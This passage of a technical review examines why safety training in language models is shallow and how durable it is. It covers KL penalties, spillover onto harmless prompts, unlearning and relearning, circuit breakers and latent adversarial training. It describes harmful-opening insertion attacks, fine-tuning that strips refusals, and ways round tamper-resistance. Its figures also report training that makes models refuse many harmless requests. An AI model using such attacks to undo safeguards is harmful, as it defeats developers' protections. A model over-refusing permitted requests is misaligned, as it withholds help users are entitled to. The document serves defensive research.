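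The size of the gradient also depends on the form of the new objective. Young's recovery penalty has a gradient proportional to $p(1-p)$ in the log-odds of recovery, where $p$ is the current recovery probability. When $p$ is 0.1%, that is about 0.001. Training on written recovery examples, as Qi and colleagues did, minimizes $-\ln p$, whose gradient has size $1-p$, or 0.999. The two approaches aim at similar behaviour, but when recovery is this rare, supervised examples give a gradient about a thousand times larger for the same loss weight.

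Lyu and colleagues explain shallowness without reference to when harm is decided. They start from what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue the kind of response it has begun. Suppose that after some position the base model gives more than $1-\epsilon$ probability to the next token of each response in the safety data. They prove that

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\big\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

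where $C$ limits how fast the model's raw token scores can change with its weights. The model turns those scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which is very flat when one token already has nearly all the probability. A small change in the scores then hardly changes the output. It follows that later tokens contribute little to the gradient in supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The supervised objective in this analysis contains no KL penalty, so shallowness can arise without one.

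The theorem is less secure than the intuition behind it. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound falls substantially, to $0.14C$. But the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured levelled off at around 0.5, and with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, which is no reduction. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible, and present their measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. Their extension to many training steps also requires a learning rate small enough to limit how far the weights move in total, which assumes part of the conclusion.

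Their experiments make a stronger case that the contexts used in training matter. They devised an attack that cuts off a refusal at a random point, inserts the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways, each time mixing in harmless prompts with the original model's answers. One version learned plain refusals, another learned to refuse after a 50-token harmful opening, and a third after a 50-token harmful insertion. For each insertion example, they tried 32 positions and used the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, meaning no standard refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens.

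| Training | Insertion of 25 tokens | Insertion of 100 tokens | Opening of 25 tokens | Opening of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6 | 85.8 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 18.4 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 20.9 |
| Refusals after harmful insertions | 2.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

More training on plain refusals left the model highly vulnerable. Training on harmful openings helped against both attacks, while training on insertions worked much better against insertions and nearly as well against openings. The advantage against insertions also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, though on Gemma the insertion-trained model was worse against openings, with 29.2% of 100-token attacks succeeding compared with 22.6% for the opening-trained model. All three versions trained on the same harmful requests, with the same balance between safety and harmless data, so the difference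 in robustness came from the contexts in which they practised refusing. Lyu and colleagues didn't measure how far each version moved from the original, so the experiment doesn't show whether the more robust ones diverged more.

### Spillover onto harmless prompts

Divergence on harmful text alone doesn't imply the loss of fluency and knowledge that Young worries about. Bach and colleagues changed how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose its tokens, which greatly raised its divergence on harmful text, yet its scores on seven of nine general benchmarks moved by less than one point. The other two were MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which fell from 68.0% to 66.8%, and a test of recognizing toxic language, which fell from 53.3% to 48.6%. However, this intervention left the weights unchanged, while training changes the same weights that produce the answers to harmless prompts.

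In practice, the argument is therefore about spillover, the unwanted change on harmless prompts caused by training on harmful ones. A developer may want to change the model's behavior only after a harmful opening, but find that every available update that does this also changes its behavior elsewhere.

A KL penalty may not prevent a model from losing earlier abilities. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss of reward on an earlier task is at most proportional to the square root of the divergence on that task's prefixes. The usual penalty in GRPO covers only the current prompts, and the paper points out that it protects earlier abilities only if those prompts resemble the old ones. If safety training uses only harmful prompts, the penalty restrains the change that developers want and does not cover mathematics questions.

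Lee and colleagues provide some of the clearest figures on spillover. They compared direct refusal training, which teaches a fixed short thought followed by a refusal, with their own method, ThinkSafe, which trains the model on safe responses it generated itself. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on HarmBench (a set of harmful requests), the percentage of harmless requests refused, and average accuracy on four math and science tests.

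| Model and training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, original | 68.44 | 5.2 | 44.95 |
| Direct refusal | 43.85 | 83.6 | 40.62 |
| Self-generated data | 40.37 | 6.4 | 43.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 38.21 | 0.8 | 74.47 |
| Direct refusal | 33.06 | 32.0 | 74.29 |
| Self-generated data | 9.63 | 2.8 | 77.18 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 35.05 | 0.4 | 76.08 |
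| Direct refusal | 24.42 | 37.6 | 77.98 |
| Self-generated data | 9.14 | 1.2 | 78.42 |

Direct refusal training raised the smallest model's refusal rate from 5.2% to 83.6% on harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones, which implies a divergence of at least 2.03 nats on those prompts. Making the original model perfectly safe on HarmBench would require only about 1.15 nats per prompt, if all the prompts were equally difficult. The trained model still wasn't safe, despite the larger divergence on harmless requests. With self-generated data, the rise in refusals of harmless requests implies a minimum divergence of only 0.001 nats.

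The larger models didn't pay in reasoning. Direct refusal training hardly affected the 4B model's average, and the 8B model's rose. Both nevertheless began to refuse about a third of the harmless requests, so a developer who checked only mathematics scores would have missed the damage. (Direct refusal did beat self-generated data on another set of harmful requests for the smallest model, with 11.8% harmful responses against 33.9%.)

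The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-generated data, because ThinkSafe also trains on harmless prompts and on longer reasoning about safety, and Lee and colleagues ran each competing method with its original settings. In a more informative experiment, they applied their procedure to Qwen3-1.7B and to a DeepSeek model of similar size, then trained each on the other's data. Qwen's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. The size of the model that wrote the data can't explain this drop, so the likely cause is a mismatch in how the two models respond.

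But unfamiliar data isn't always harmful. For the original Qwen3-1.7B, text from a competing method called STAR-1 was much harder to predict than ThinkSafe's own text, with a perplexity of 7.35 against 1.55. Yet the reasoning average after STAR-1 training was 65.0, slightly above both the original model's 64.9 and ThinkSafe's 64.4.

Lee and colleagues also tried keeping the smallest model closer to its starting point on harmless prompts. For those prompts, they replaced the ordinary training loss with a KL divergence from the original model, computed over all possible next tokens. The reasoning average rose from 43.97 to 45.5. The combined rate of harmful responses and unnecessary refusals, averaged over four tests, fell from 29.65% to 26.4%. Safety therefore improved when the model stayed closer to the original on harmless prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a general trade-off between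 closeness and safety. However, this result comes from one model, and the tests didn't start the model's responses with harmful text.

### The safety tax

Researchers call a loss of ability caused by safety training an alignment tax or, for reasoning models, a safety tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a Qwen chat model, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. Training on direct refusals cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but it also lowered average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The original chat model had scored 40.8%, so safety training removed more accuracy than reasoning training had added.

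When the training refusals included long reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers to harmful questions were still harmful. The same examples lowered a DeepSeek model's score on a test of graduate-level science by one point. The examples originally came from another DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that safety data closer to a model's own distribution does less damage. The cross-training results from Lee and colleagues support this conjecture.

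Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment is a poor test of that claim because the safety examples were all harmful questions, with nothing to preserve the model's behaviour elsewhere. Later methods have done much better. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, treats the trade-off as a kind of forgetting and restricts safety updates to directions that should leave general ability unchanged, at least for small steps.

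Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, avoided most of the loss of ability without any general-purpose training data. They added a "refusal direction" to a model's internal activations, which made it refuse everything, and used this altered model as a teacher. They then trained the original model towards the teacher on 100 harmful requests, counting the divergence only on 50 tokens associated with refusal. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of harmful answers over seven benchmarks fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while the average score on five ability tests rose from 68.9 to 69.2. Across the four models they tried, the ability average never fell by more than 0.8 points. The safety gains were small for the two Llama models, and for one of them the rate of harmful answers fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%.

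A competing method in the same comparison did far worse. It comes from *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, which concluded that robust models must deviate further from unaligned ones. In Li and colleagues' runs, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's ability average to 54.2 and Llama-3-8B's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 66.3% to 1.4%. Some of this loss may be due to how they configured a competitor's method. The SafeSteer results show that a model can become safer on plain harmful requests with little spillover, but all the models already refused most of those requests, and the benchmarks didn't test whether a model could recover after beginning a harmful response.

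### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

*RL's Razor* provides the best empirical evidence that moving a model far from its starting distribution harms its other abilities, though it does not study refusal. It compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Both methods taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model the new task, but reinforcement learning did much less damage to its other abilities, even without a KL penalty. The paper attributes the difference to how far each method moved the model's output distribution on the new task.

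In the paper's image-classification experiment, where training could run to completion, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting when calculated with the original model first, and 93% with the trained model first, as in the RLHF penalty. Measures of change in the weights accounted for between 34% and 58%, and changes in internal activations for about 55% at most. For language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. The image-classification experiment also included supervised training on labels chosen to solve the task with the least possible divergence, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

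If this pattern holds for safety training, it weakens the defence that harmful prompts are rare. Divergence on the training task predicts damage elsewhere, and in safety training that task consists of the harmful prompts and supplied openings, where the model has to change most. The rarity of these prompts in everyday use doesn't reduce that divergence. A change of 6.8 nats after each supplied opening could add almost nothing to aggregate KL and still predict noticeable damage elsewhere. This seems to be the most serious version of the argument that depth requires divergence.

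But the pattern isn't reliable enough to support that conclusion alone. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and found that the link between divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold. They also found that a KL penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of their reinforcement learning runs. Instead, training on responses from the model's current version reduced forgetting. When Llama-3.1-8B learned a general-knowledge task, supervised training on another model's answers lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points, while reinforcement learning left that average essentially unchanged and produced a larger gain on the task itself.

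Supervised training on answers that the model had generated before training also caused severe forgetting, so self-generated data does not always prevent spillover. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented the forgetting. ThinkSafe generates its data only once but reports little loss, possibly because it used a learning rate ten times lower than the default in *Retaining by Doing* and updated only a small set of added weights.

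Neither forgetting study trained models to stop a harmful answer they had already begun. Qi and colleagues' recovery training comes closer to directly testing what a model loses when its refusal is made deeper. Training on longer harmful openings made refusal much deeper, while the model's AlpacaEval win rate fell only slightly.

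## The argument that closeness of outputs does not settle robustness

A third argument is that the distance between output distributions, which the first two arguments rely on, is the wrong measure for durability. Suppose two models give exactly the same probability to every response to every prompt, but further fine-tuning undoes the safe behaviour of only one of them. Any quantity computed from output probabilities, including KL divergence, then has the same value for both models, so it cannot predict which of them will stay safe.

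Such pairs exist. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give an example with only two weights, $a$ and $b$. The network multiplies its input, which is always 1 or −1, by $ab$. It outputs zero for every input if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and also if both weights are zero. Now suppose someone fine-tunes it to reproduce its input, which requires $ab = 1$. The loss and its gradient are

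$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (ab-1)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (ab-1)\,a$$

Starting from $(0, 1)$, one gradient step of size 1 moves the weights to $(1, 1)$, where the loss is zero. Starting from $(0, 0)$, both gradients are zero and the weights never move. The two networks behave identically, yet one learns the task in a single step and the other never learns it. (A small random nudge to the weights would free the second network, so nobody should rely on this particular kind of resistance.)

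### Certifying, requiring and forbidding

Examples like this can support three different claims about output-level constraints, and each claim needs its own evidence.

If even one model satisfies an output-level constraint and is still fragile, then satisfying that constraint does not guarantee durability.

A constraint that keeps a model's outputs close to its pretrained distribution cannot require durability if nothing in training under that constraint favours a durable model over a fragile one. Training might still produce a durable model, but the durability would have to come from something else, such as the starting weights.

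A requirement that a model's outputs stay close to those of the pretrained model cannot rule out robust safety if some robustly safe model meets it. This is the most important point about the KL penalty, because people who blame the penalty for fragile safety are claiming that it rules out the robust models.

The argument doesn't extend to token depth. If two models give the same probabilities after every prefix, including harmful ones, they are equally likely to stop partway through a harmful answer, because those probabilities determine whether they stop. Their token depth can differ only if the comparison leaves out some prefixes, as the usual KL penalty does with prefixes the trained model never reaches. The argument also doesn't rule out a statistical link between divergence and durability, in either direction, among models produced by one ordinary training method.

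### Imitating a model that never learned

The most direct experiment is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by Lee and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ThinkSafe). They trained small models from scratch so they knew exactly what each had seen. One model, with 100 million parameters, was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. Another of the same design, which they call the oracle, was trained only on the English. The goal was to make the first model forget its Korean, as though it had never seen any, while keeping its English.

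They trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialized network to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on English and Korean text, using KL divergence as the loss. Both models' divergence from the oracle fell towards zero. They then tried to restore the Korean by training each model on Korean text for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, at each of ten learning rates. They recorded the best result an attacker could have achieved at each point.

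The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the network that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where 300-million-parameter models had to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division. The difference appeared at every learning rate, so it didn't depend on which one the attacker chose.

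This is good evidence that closeness of outputs does not guarantee durability, since a model can imitate an ideally ignorant one almost perfectly and still easily regain the missing knowledge. It also supports the claim about requiring durability, because both students were trained with the same loss and data, and the result depended on their starting weights.

Both students also moved roughly the same distance from the original bilingual model, because both ended up with nearly the oracle's outputs. Both had changed a great deal on Korean text, but only one was durable.

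Lee and colleagues also tested ordinary unlearning, which trains a model to lose a capability. Two of their models moved very far from their original predictions on Korean text, with little effect on other text, yet both relearned Korean quickly. The first was trained with MaxEnt, which pushes the model's predictions on Korean towards a uniform distribution. Its loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38 nats per token, which made the correct next token typically more than 7,000 times less likely, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The second was trained with GradDiff, which directly trains the model to predict Korean badly, and its Korean loss rose to 35.1.

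The experiment doesn't fully match the argument, because the students' average divergence from the oracle was close to zero but not exactly zero, and small differences in their outputs may have remained. The two-weight example doesn't have this problem, but it is much simpler than a language model.

### Damaging the weights and repairing the outputs

A developer using this result can't normally start from an oracle, because building one requires filtering all the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a new, randomly initialized network to imitate an unlearned model. The unlearned ability was much harder to restore in the new network than in its teacher, and in some cases the new network resisted restoration nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The results depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, the weakest came from the unlearning method RMU,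 whose teacher scored 62% on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

Training a new network costs about as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried replacing only part of the old weights. Their method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by training it to imitate its undamaged self. The damaged weights are

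$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights like those used to initialize a network, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ is the share of the old weights that it replaces. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the network starts afresh. Repair continues until the model recovers 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or until it has gone once through the pretraining data.

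More damage made the model more durable, but repairing it took more compute. For Korean, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The size of the noise mattered less, and shrinking the weights could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, a considerable advantage, but 60% of pretraining compute is still a very large amount for a frontier model.

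Lee and colleagues then applied a mild version of the method to Gemma-2-2B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. This made the knowledge harder to restore under seven kinds of attack, but lowered the model's MMLU score by an average of 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since the text they used for the repair amounted to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

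UNDO's repair stage minimizes an ordinary KL divergence between outputs, so a KL objective is compatible with durability if something else changes the weights.

All of this concerns removing a capability, which is different from teaching a model to refuse. The oracle has no Korean to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the language. A model trained to refuse usually keeps the harmful knowledge, so an attacker only has to stop the refusals, which took six gradient steps for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training a new network to imitate a refusing model might not solve this. If the imitation data included harmful text, and the refusing model still predicted that text well after the first few words, the new network would learn it too. Lee and colleagues didn't test refusal, so their results show that a model's outputs don't always determine how durable its training is, but not how durable refusal could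 be.

### Similar outputs from different representations

A natural explanation for the Korean result is that the student initialized from the bilingual model kept its old internal representations. This is possible only if two models with similar outputs can have different internal representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that they can, at least in the last layer.

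They study models whose final step has the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top} g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^{\top} g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's final representation of the text so far, and $g(y)$ is a fixed output vector for token $y$. A token is likely when its output vector points in nearly the same direction as the representation. Standard language models have this form.

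Nielsen and colleagues build a pair of models. In the first, every output vector has the same length, $\rho$, and each context's representation points most nearly towards the output vector of one favoured token. To make the second, they permute the output vectors so that each token gets another token's vector, and move each representation so that it makes the same angle with its favoured token's new vector as it made with the old one.

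Both models give the highest probability to the same token in every context. As $\rho$ grows, that probability approaches 1 in each model, so the KL divergence between them tends to zero. But the representations do not change, and with a suitable permutation, no linear transformation turns one model's representations into the other's.

In a numerical example, the divergence fell from 0.89 nats at $\rho = 3$ to 0.0001 at $\rho = 18$. A standard measure of linear similarity, which equals 1 when one set of representations is a linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001. (Linear transformations are the right standard because a model can rotate or stretch its representations, compensate in its output vectors, and give exactly the same outputs.)

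The two models differ in which of the unlikely tokens they make most probable, and KL divergence gives that difference almost no weight. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement between two training runs of an image classifier. In one run, the representations of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, and in the other between those of cars and horses. But the two classifiers were about 1.1 nats apart, so they show that models with similar accuracy can have different internal representations, which is a weaker result than the theorem.

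### What closer matching would guarantee

Nielsen and colleagues restate an earlier theorem about models whose outputs are exactly equal, not just close. If two models of this form give identical probabilities for every input and every token, their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. The theorem assumes that the representations and output vectors of one model span the whole representation space. This assumption is easy to satisfy in a language model, which has far more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

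They also define a stricter distance between output distributions, based on how much the differences between the two models' log-probabilities vary, with unlikely tokens counting fully. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the final representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. Unrelated representations have a dissimilarity of about 1, so for a model with 4,096 dimensions the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00012. The distance between the two image classifiers was 1.55.

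A follow-up paper by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and the logit distance is the root-mean-square difference between two models' logits after centering. A small logit distance guarantees similar final representations. KL divergence limits the logit distance if both models give every token a probability of at least some $\tau$ (a weaker bound holds if only one of them does). When both do,

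$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\ln \tau)^2}{\tau}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't be larger than 1/50,000. At that value the bound multiplies the divergence by about 23 million, so a divergence of 0.0001 nats would allow a squared logit distance of more than 2,000. The divergence would have to be under about 0.00000004 nats for the bound to fall below 1. The bound is even looser for a real model, which gives many tokens probabilities far below 1/50,000.

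In another experiment in the follow-up paper, image models learned to imitate a teacher that could identify 33 classes of birds. A linear classifier could also recover each bird's attributes, such as the colour of its crest, from the teacher's final representations 92% of the time. Students trained with a KL loss identified the classes with 93% accuracy, against the teacher's 91%, but a linear classifier could recover the attributes from their representations only 6% of the time, where chance is 3%. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, it could recover the attributes 72% or 75% of the time, depending on the version of the loss.

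This failure is striking, but the students trained on KL ended up with a larger KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained on logits, so the experiment doesn't quite show that such a failure can occur when KL divergence is small. It mainly shows what training with a KL loss can fail to achieve in practice. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the idea on language models.

These papers show that KL divergence, at the values that occur in training, does little to constrain the final representation. They don't show that outputs place no limits on what happens inside a model, since both of the stricter distances depend only on output probabilities. They also don't settle the question for earlier layers, because nobody has a comparable theorem for those.

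### Durability belongs to the weights

Even identical final representations wouldn't settle durability. Further training acts on weights, and many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

The two-weight network shows how this affects speed. If $a$ is zero and $b$ is some number $s$, the output is zero whatever $s$ is. With learning rate $\eta$, the first step of fine-tuning changes $a$ to $\eta s$, so the output weight $ab$ becomes $\eta s^2$. Doubling $s$ therefore quadruples the first change in $ab$ without affecting the network's initial behaviour.

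An attacker can cancel this effect by choosing a different learning rate, so a single measurement of relearning speed may reflect a poor choice of rate. Lee and colleagues guard against this by searching over ten rates. But tuning the learning rate doesn't remove every such difference. Rosati and colleagues removed a task from a small language model, BERT-Tiny, and then rescaled some of its weights in a way that left its outputs and representations unchanged. In a single run of this comparison, relearning took 280 steps before the rescaling and 25 after, with the same range of learning rates available in both cases.

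They found the same sensitivity in two much larger models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained one on ordinary text and the other on text filtered to exclude dangerous biology. Before rescaling, the unfiltered model needed 125 updates to reach 60% accuracy on a set of biology questions used for fine-tuning, and the filtered model needed 150. Rescaling lowered the filtered model's count to 125 but raised the unfiltered model's to 225, which made the unfiltered model look more durable even though it had been trained on all the excluded text. These results show that part of a measured difference in durability can come from how the weights happen to encode a function. The runs were short and used three random seeds, so they don't show that filtering is useless.

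This also complicates the use of an oracle as the gold standard. In the BERT experiment, a model that had never been trained on the task learned it in about 75 steps, while models that had learned the task and then had it removed took about 252 on average. Never having seen the data doesn't guarantee the slowest relearning, because what a model learned elsewhere may already be most of what the task needs. (The untrained model was also worse at the tasks the others had kept, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

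Measuring the distance between weights instead of outputs wouldn't settle robustness either. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the total size of the weight change is a poor guide to how well unlearning will last, and proposes looking at which weights change. On this account, a durable update mainly changes the weights that matter for the unwanted material and avoids those that matter for everything else.

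### What an output constraint can forbid

Durability in this narrow sense can improve even with zero divergence. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, describe a one-time change to a model's weights that preserves its outputs but slows later fine-tuning. The change increases the curvature of the loss, which forces anyone who fine-tunes the model to take smaller steps. They prove that the change slows standard training methods when nobody is trying to get around it.

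The protection slows harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning. An attacker who knows enough about the method can also restore the original speed by adding to the model, with an overhead that grows only linearly with the model's size. Rosati and colleagues show that this weakness affects a broad class of methods that slow convergence. So a model can be made more durable under an output-level constraint, but this method doesn't make it durable enough to stop a determined attacker.

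Refusal is itself an output, so a limit on output divergence also limits how much training can change the refusal rate. Suppose a reference model refuses a harmful prompt 20% of the time, and a developer limits the divergence on that prompt to 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the trained model's refusal rate must stay below 30%, and the exact limit is about 28%. Reaching 90% would require a divergence of 1.15 nats, so no training method can produce reliable refusal under this constraint, however it changes the network's internals.

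A divergence limit restricts token depth even more. If the reference model recovers from a supplied harmful opening 0.1% of the time, a limit of 0.02 nats after that opening allows the trained model to recover at most about 1.2% of the time.

The effect of the limit again depends on which prompts it is averaged over. A limit of 0.02 nats averaged over ordinary use, where harmful prompts are rare, would leave ample room for reliable refusal. But if it were averaged over a training mixture in which half the prompts are harmful, it would cap the refusal rate at about 32%.

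Removing a capability can run into the same obstacle. The bilingual model couldn't have lost its Korean under a tight limit on divergence from the original model on Korean text, because a model that has lost a language predicts text in that language differently. A developer could still tightly limit divergence on English text. Similarly, methods such as circuit breakers, which alter a model's activations on harmful requests, limit change mainly on harmless ones.

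A limit on how far a model's outputs can move from those of a reference model can't prevent the model from becoming harder to retrain, but it can rule out the safe behaviour that developers want to make durable. If the reference model complies with harmful requests and the limit is tight on those requests, the most durable model within the limit will also comply.

### Ordinary fine-tuning with a KL penalty

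If the reference model already behaves safely, however, a KL penalty helps to preserve its behaviour. Elcock, Shen and colleagues showed this in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (July 2026). They fine-tuned four chat models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, then measured changes in 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, flattery of the user, and willingness to accept correction.

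For two models with about 3 billion parameters, they added a penalty for divergence from the original chat model and varied its strength, $\beta$. The table gives results across 112 combinations of model, training task and behavioural measure. A measure counts as shifted if a statistical test showed that it changed by more than 5 percentage points, as unchanged if a test showed that it changed by less than that, and as unclear otherwise.

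| KL penalty, β | Average change, in percentage points | Shifted | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

The weakest penalty had little effect, while the strongest halved the average change. The penalty was computed only on mathematics and coding text, so keeping the model close to the reference on that text also kept it somewhat closer on very different prompts. It reduced both beneficial and harmful changes, as expected, because it depends only on distance from the reference.

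For each of seven concepts, Elcock and colleagues also measured the distance between a model's average activations on two contrasting kinds of example, such as power-seeking and neutral choices. Supervised fine-tuning without a penalty shrank several of these distances. For one model trained on mathematics, the distance for refusal was 87% of its original size with the weakest penalty and 92% with stronger ones. Across the fine-tuned models, changes in these distances correlated with changes in behaviour. The strength of the correlation ranged from 0.57 for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking, and was 0.81 for refusal.

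Unlike in the constructed examples, outputs and representations tended to move together in ordinary fine-tuning, and a penalty on outputs helped to preserve both. The theorem about permuted output vectors shows that the two can diverge, but not that they usually do. However, each setting had only one training run, and the activation measurements cover a single layer for each concept, so much else could have changed unnoticed. The models' overall representations kept moving away from the original during supervised fine-tuning, even when some behaviours, such as flattery, partly returned to their starting levels.

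Like the constrained fine-tuning objective that Qi and colleagues designed, this penalty protects safety only if whoever does the fine-tuning chooses to apply it.

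## Training methods that alter internal representations while holding outputs steady

Since an output penalty can't ensure durable safety, some researchers train the internal representations directly. Their methods change the activations a model computes on harmful text and add a loss term that keeps its behaviour on harmless text roughly unchanged. If this works, a developer can make a model robust while changing its output distribution little on harmless prompts, no matter how much it changes on harmful ones.

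### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduces the best-known of these methods. The method starts with a chat model and trains a small set of added weights on two collections of text. The first contains harmful answers without the requests that led to them, because a model that already refuses such requests would rarely get as far as a harmful answer. The second, called the retain set, contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and, for Llama-3, some refusals.

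At each training step, the software runs the original model and the trained model on the same text and compares their activations, $h_0$ and $h$. On harmful text, the loss is

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h_0)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations away from their old direction, and the maximum stops the push once they reach a right angle. On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two sets of activations:

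$$L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h - h_0 \rVert_2$$

The total loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big) L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting term and ends with the two terms weighted equally. Neither term depends on the model's output probabilities, so training doesn't specify what the model should write once its activations have been rerouted. It may refuse or produce incoherent text.

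The retain loss is in one respect stricter than a KL penalty. If the activations at some layer stayed the same and the later layers didn't change, the outputs would stay the same too. But the outputs can stay the same even when the activations change, as the models with permuted output vectors showed. In practice, training makes the retain loss small rather than zero, and only on text like the retain set.

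For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average rate of harmful compliance across ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. When testers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3% for Llama and from 95.0% to 4.9% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which are large gains in token depth. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of conversational quality, went from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests went from 68.8% to 68.3%.

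The evidence that outputs stayed steady is benchmark scores like these, not KL measurements. The training also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, from 2.2% to 6.2%. That implies an average KL divergence of at least 0.025 nats on those prompts.

Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the network alone. They trained a small classifier to detect harmful content in the original model's activations at each token, and replaced the response with a refusal whenever it raised an alarm. Over five test conditions, this reduced Llama-3's average rate of harmful compliance from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers, at the same rate of unnecessary refusals. So a good part of the benefit seems available without changing any representation. (The classifier had an easier test, since the attackers didn't know about it.)

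*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) concluded that the original results may overestimate robustness to attacks on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token. This criticism doesn't directly affect the results for supplied harmful openings.

### Training against perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training also works inside the network, but it makes the model's task harder instead of prescribing where its activations should go. In the version from Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each training step has two parts. For a harmful request $x$, the software first looks for a small change $\delta$ to the model's activations that makes a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ as likely as possible:

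$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(\theta, x, \delta;\ \tilde{y}\big)$$

It then updates the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the safe answer $y$ despite the perturbation $\delta^*$, by minimizing the training loss $L(\theta, x, \delta^*; y)$ for that answer. The perturbation's size is limited by $\epsilon$, and it applies at four layers and only at the tokens of the request.

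In the Llama-3 experiments, a KL penalty kept the model's predictions on harmless conversations close to the original model's. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this generally worked better than mixing in ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, the method they had used for Llama-2.

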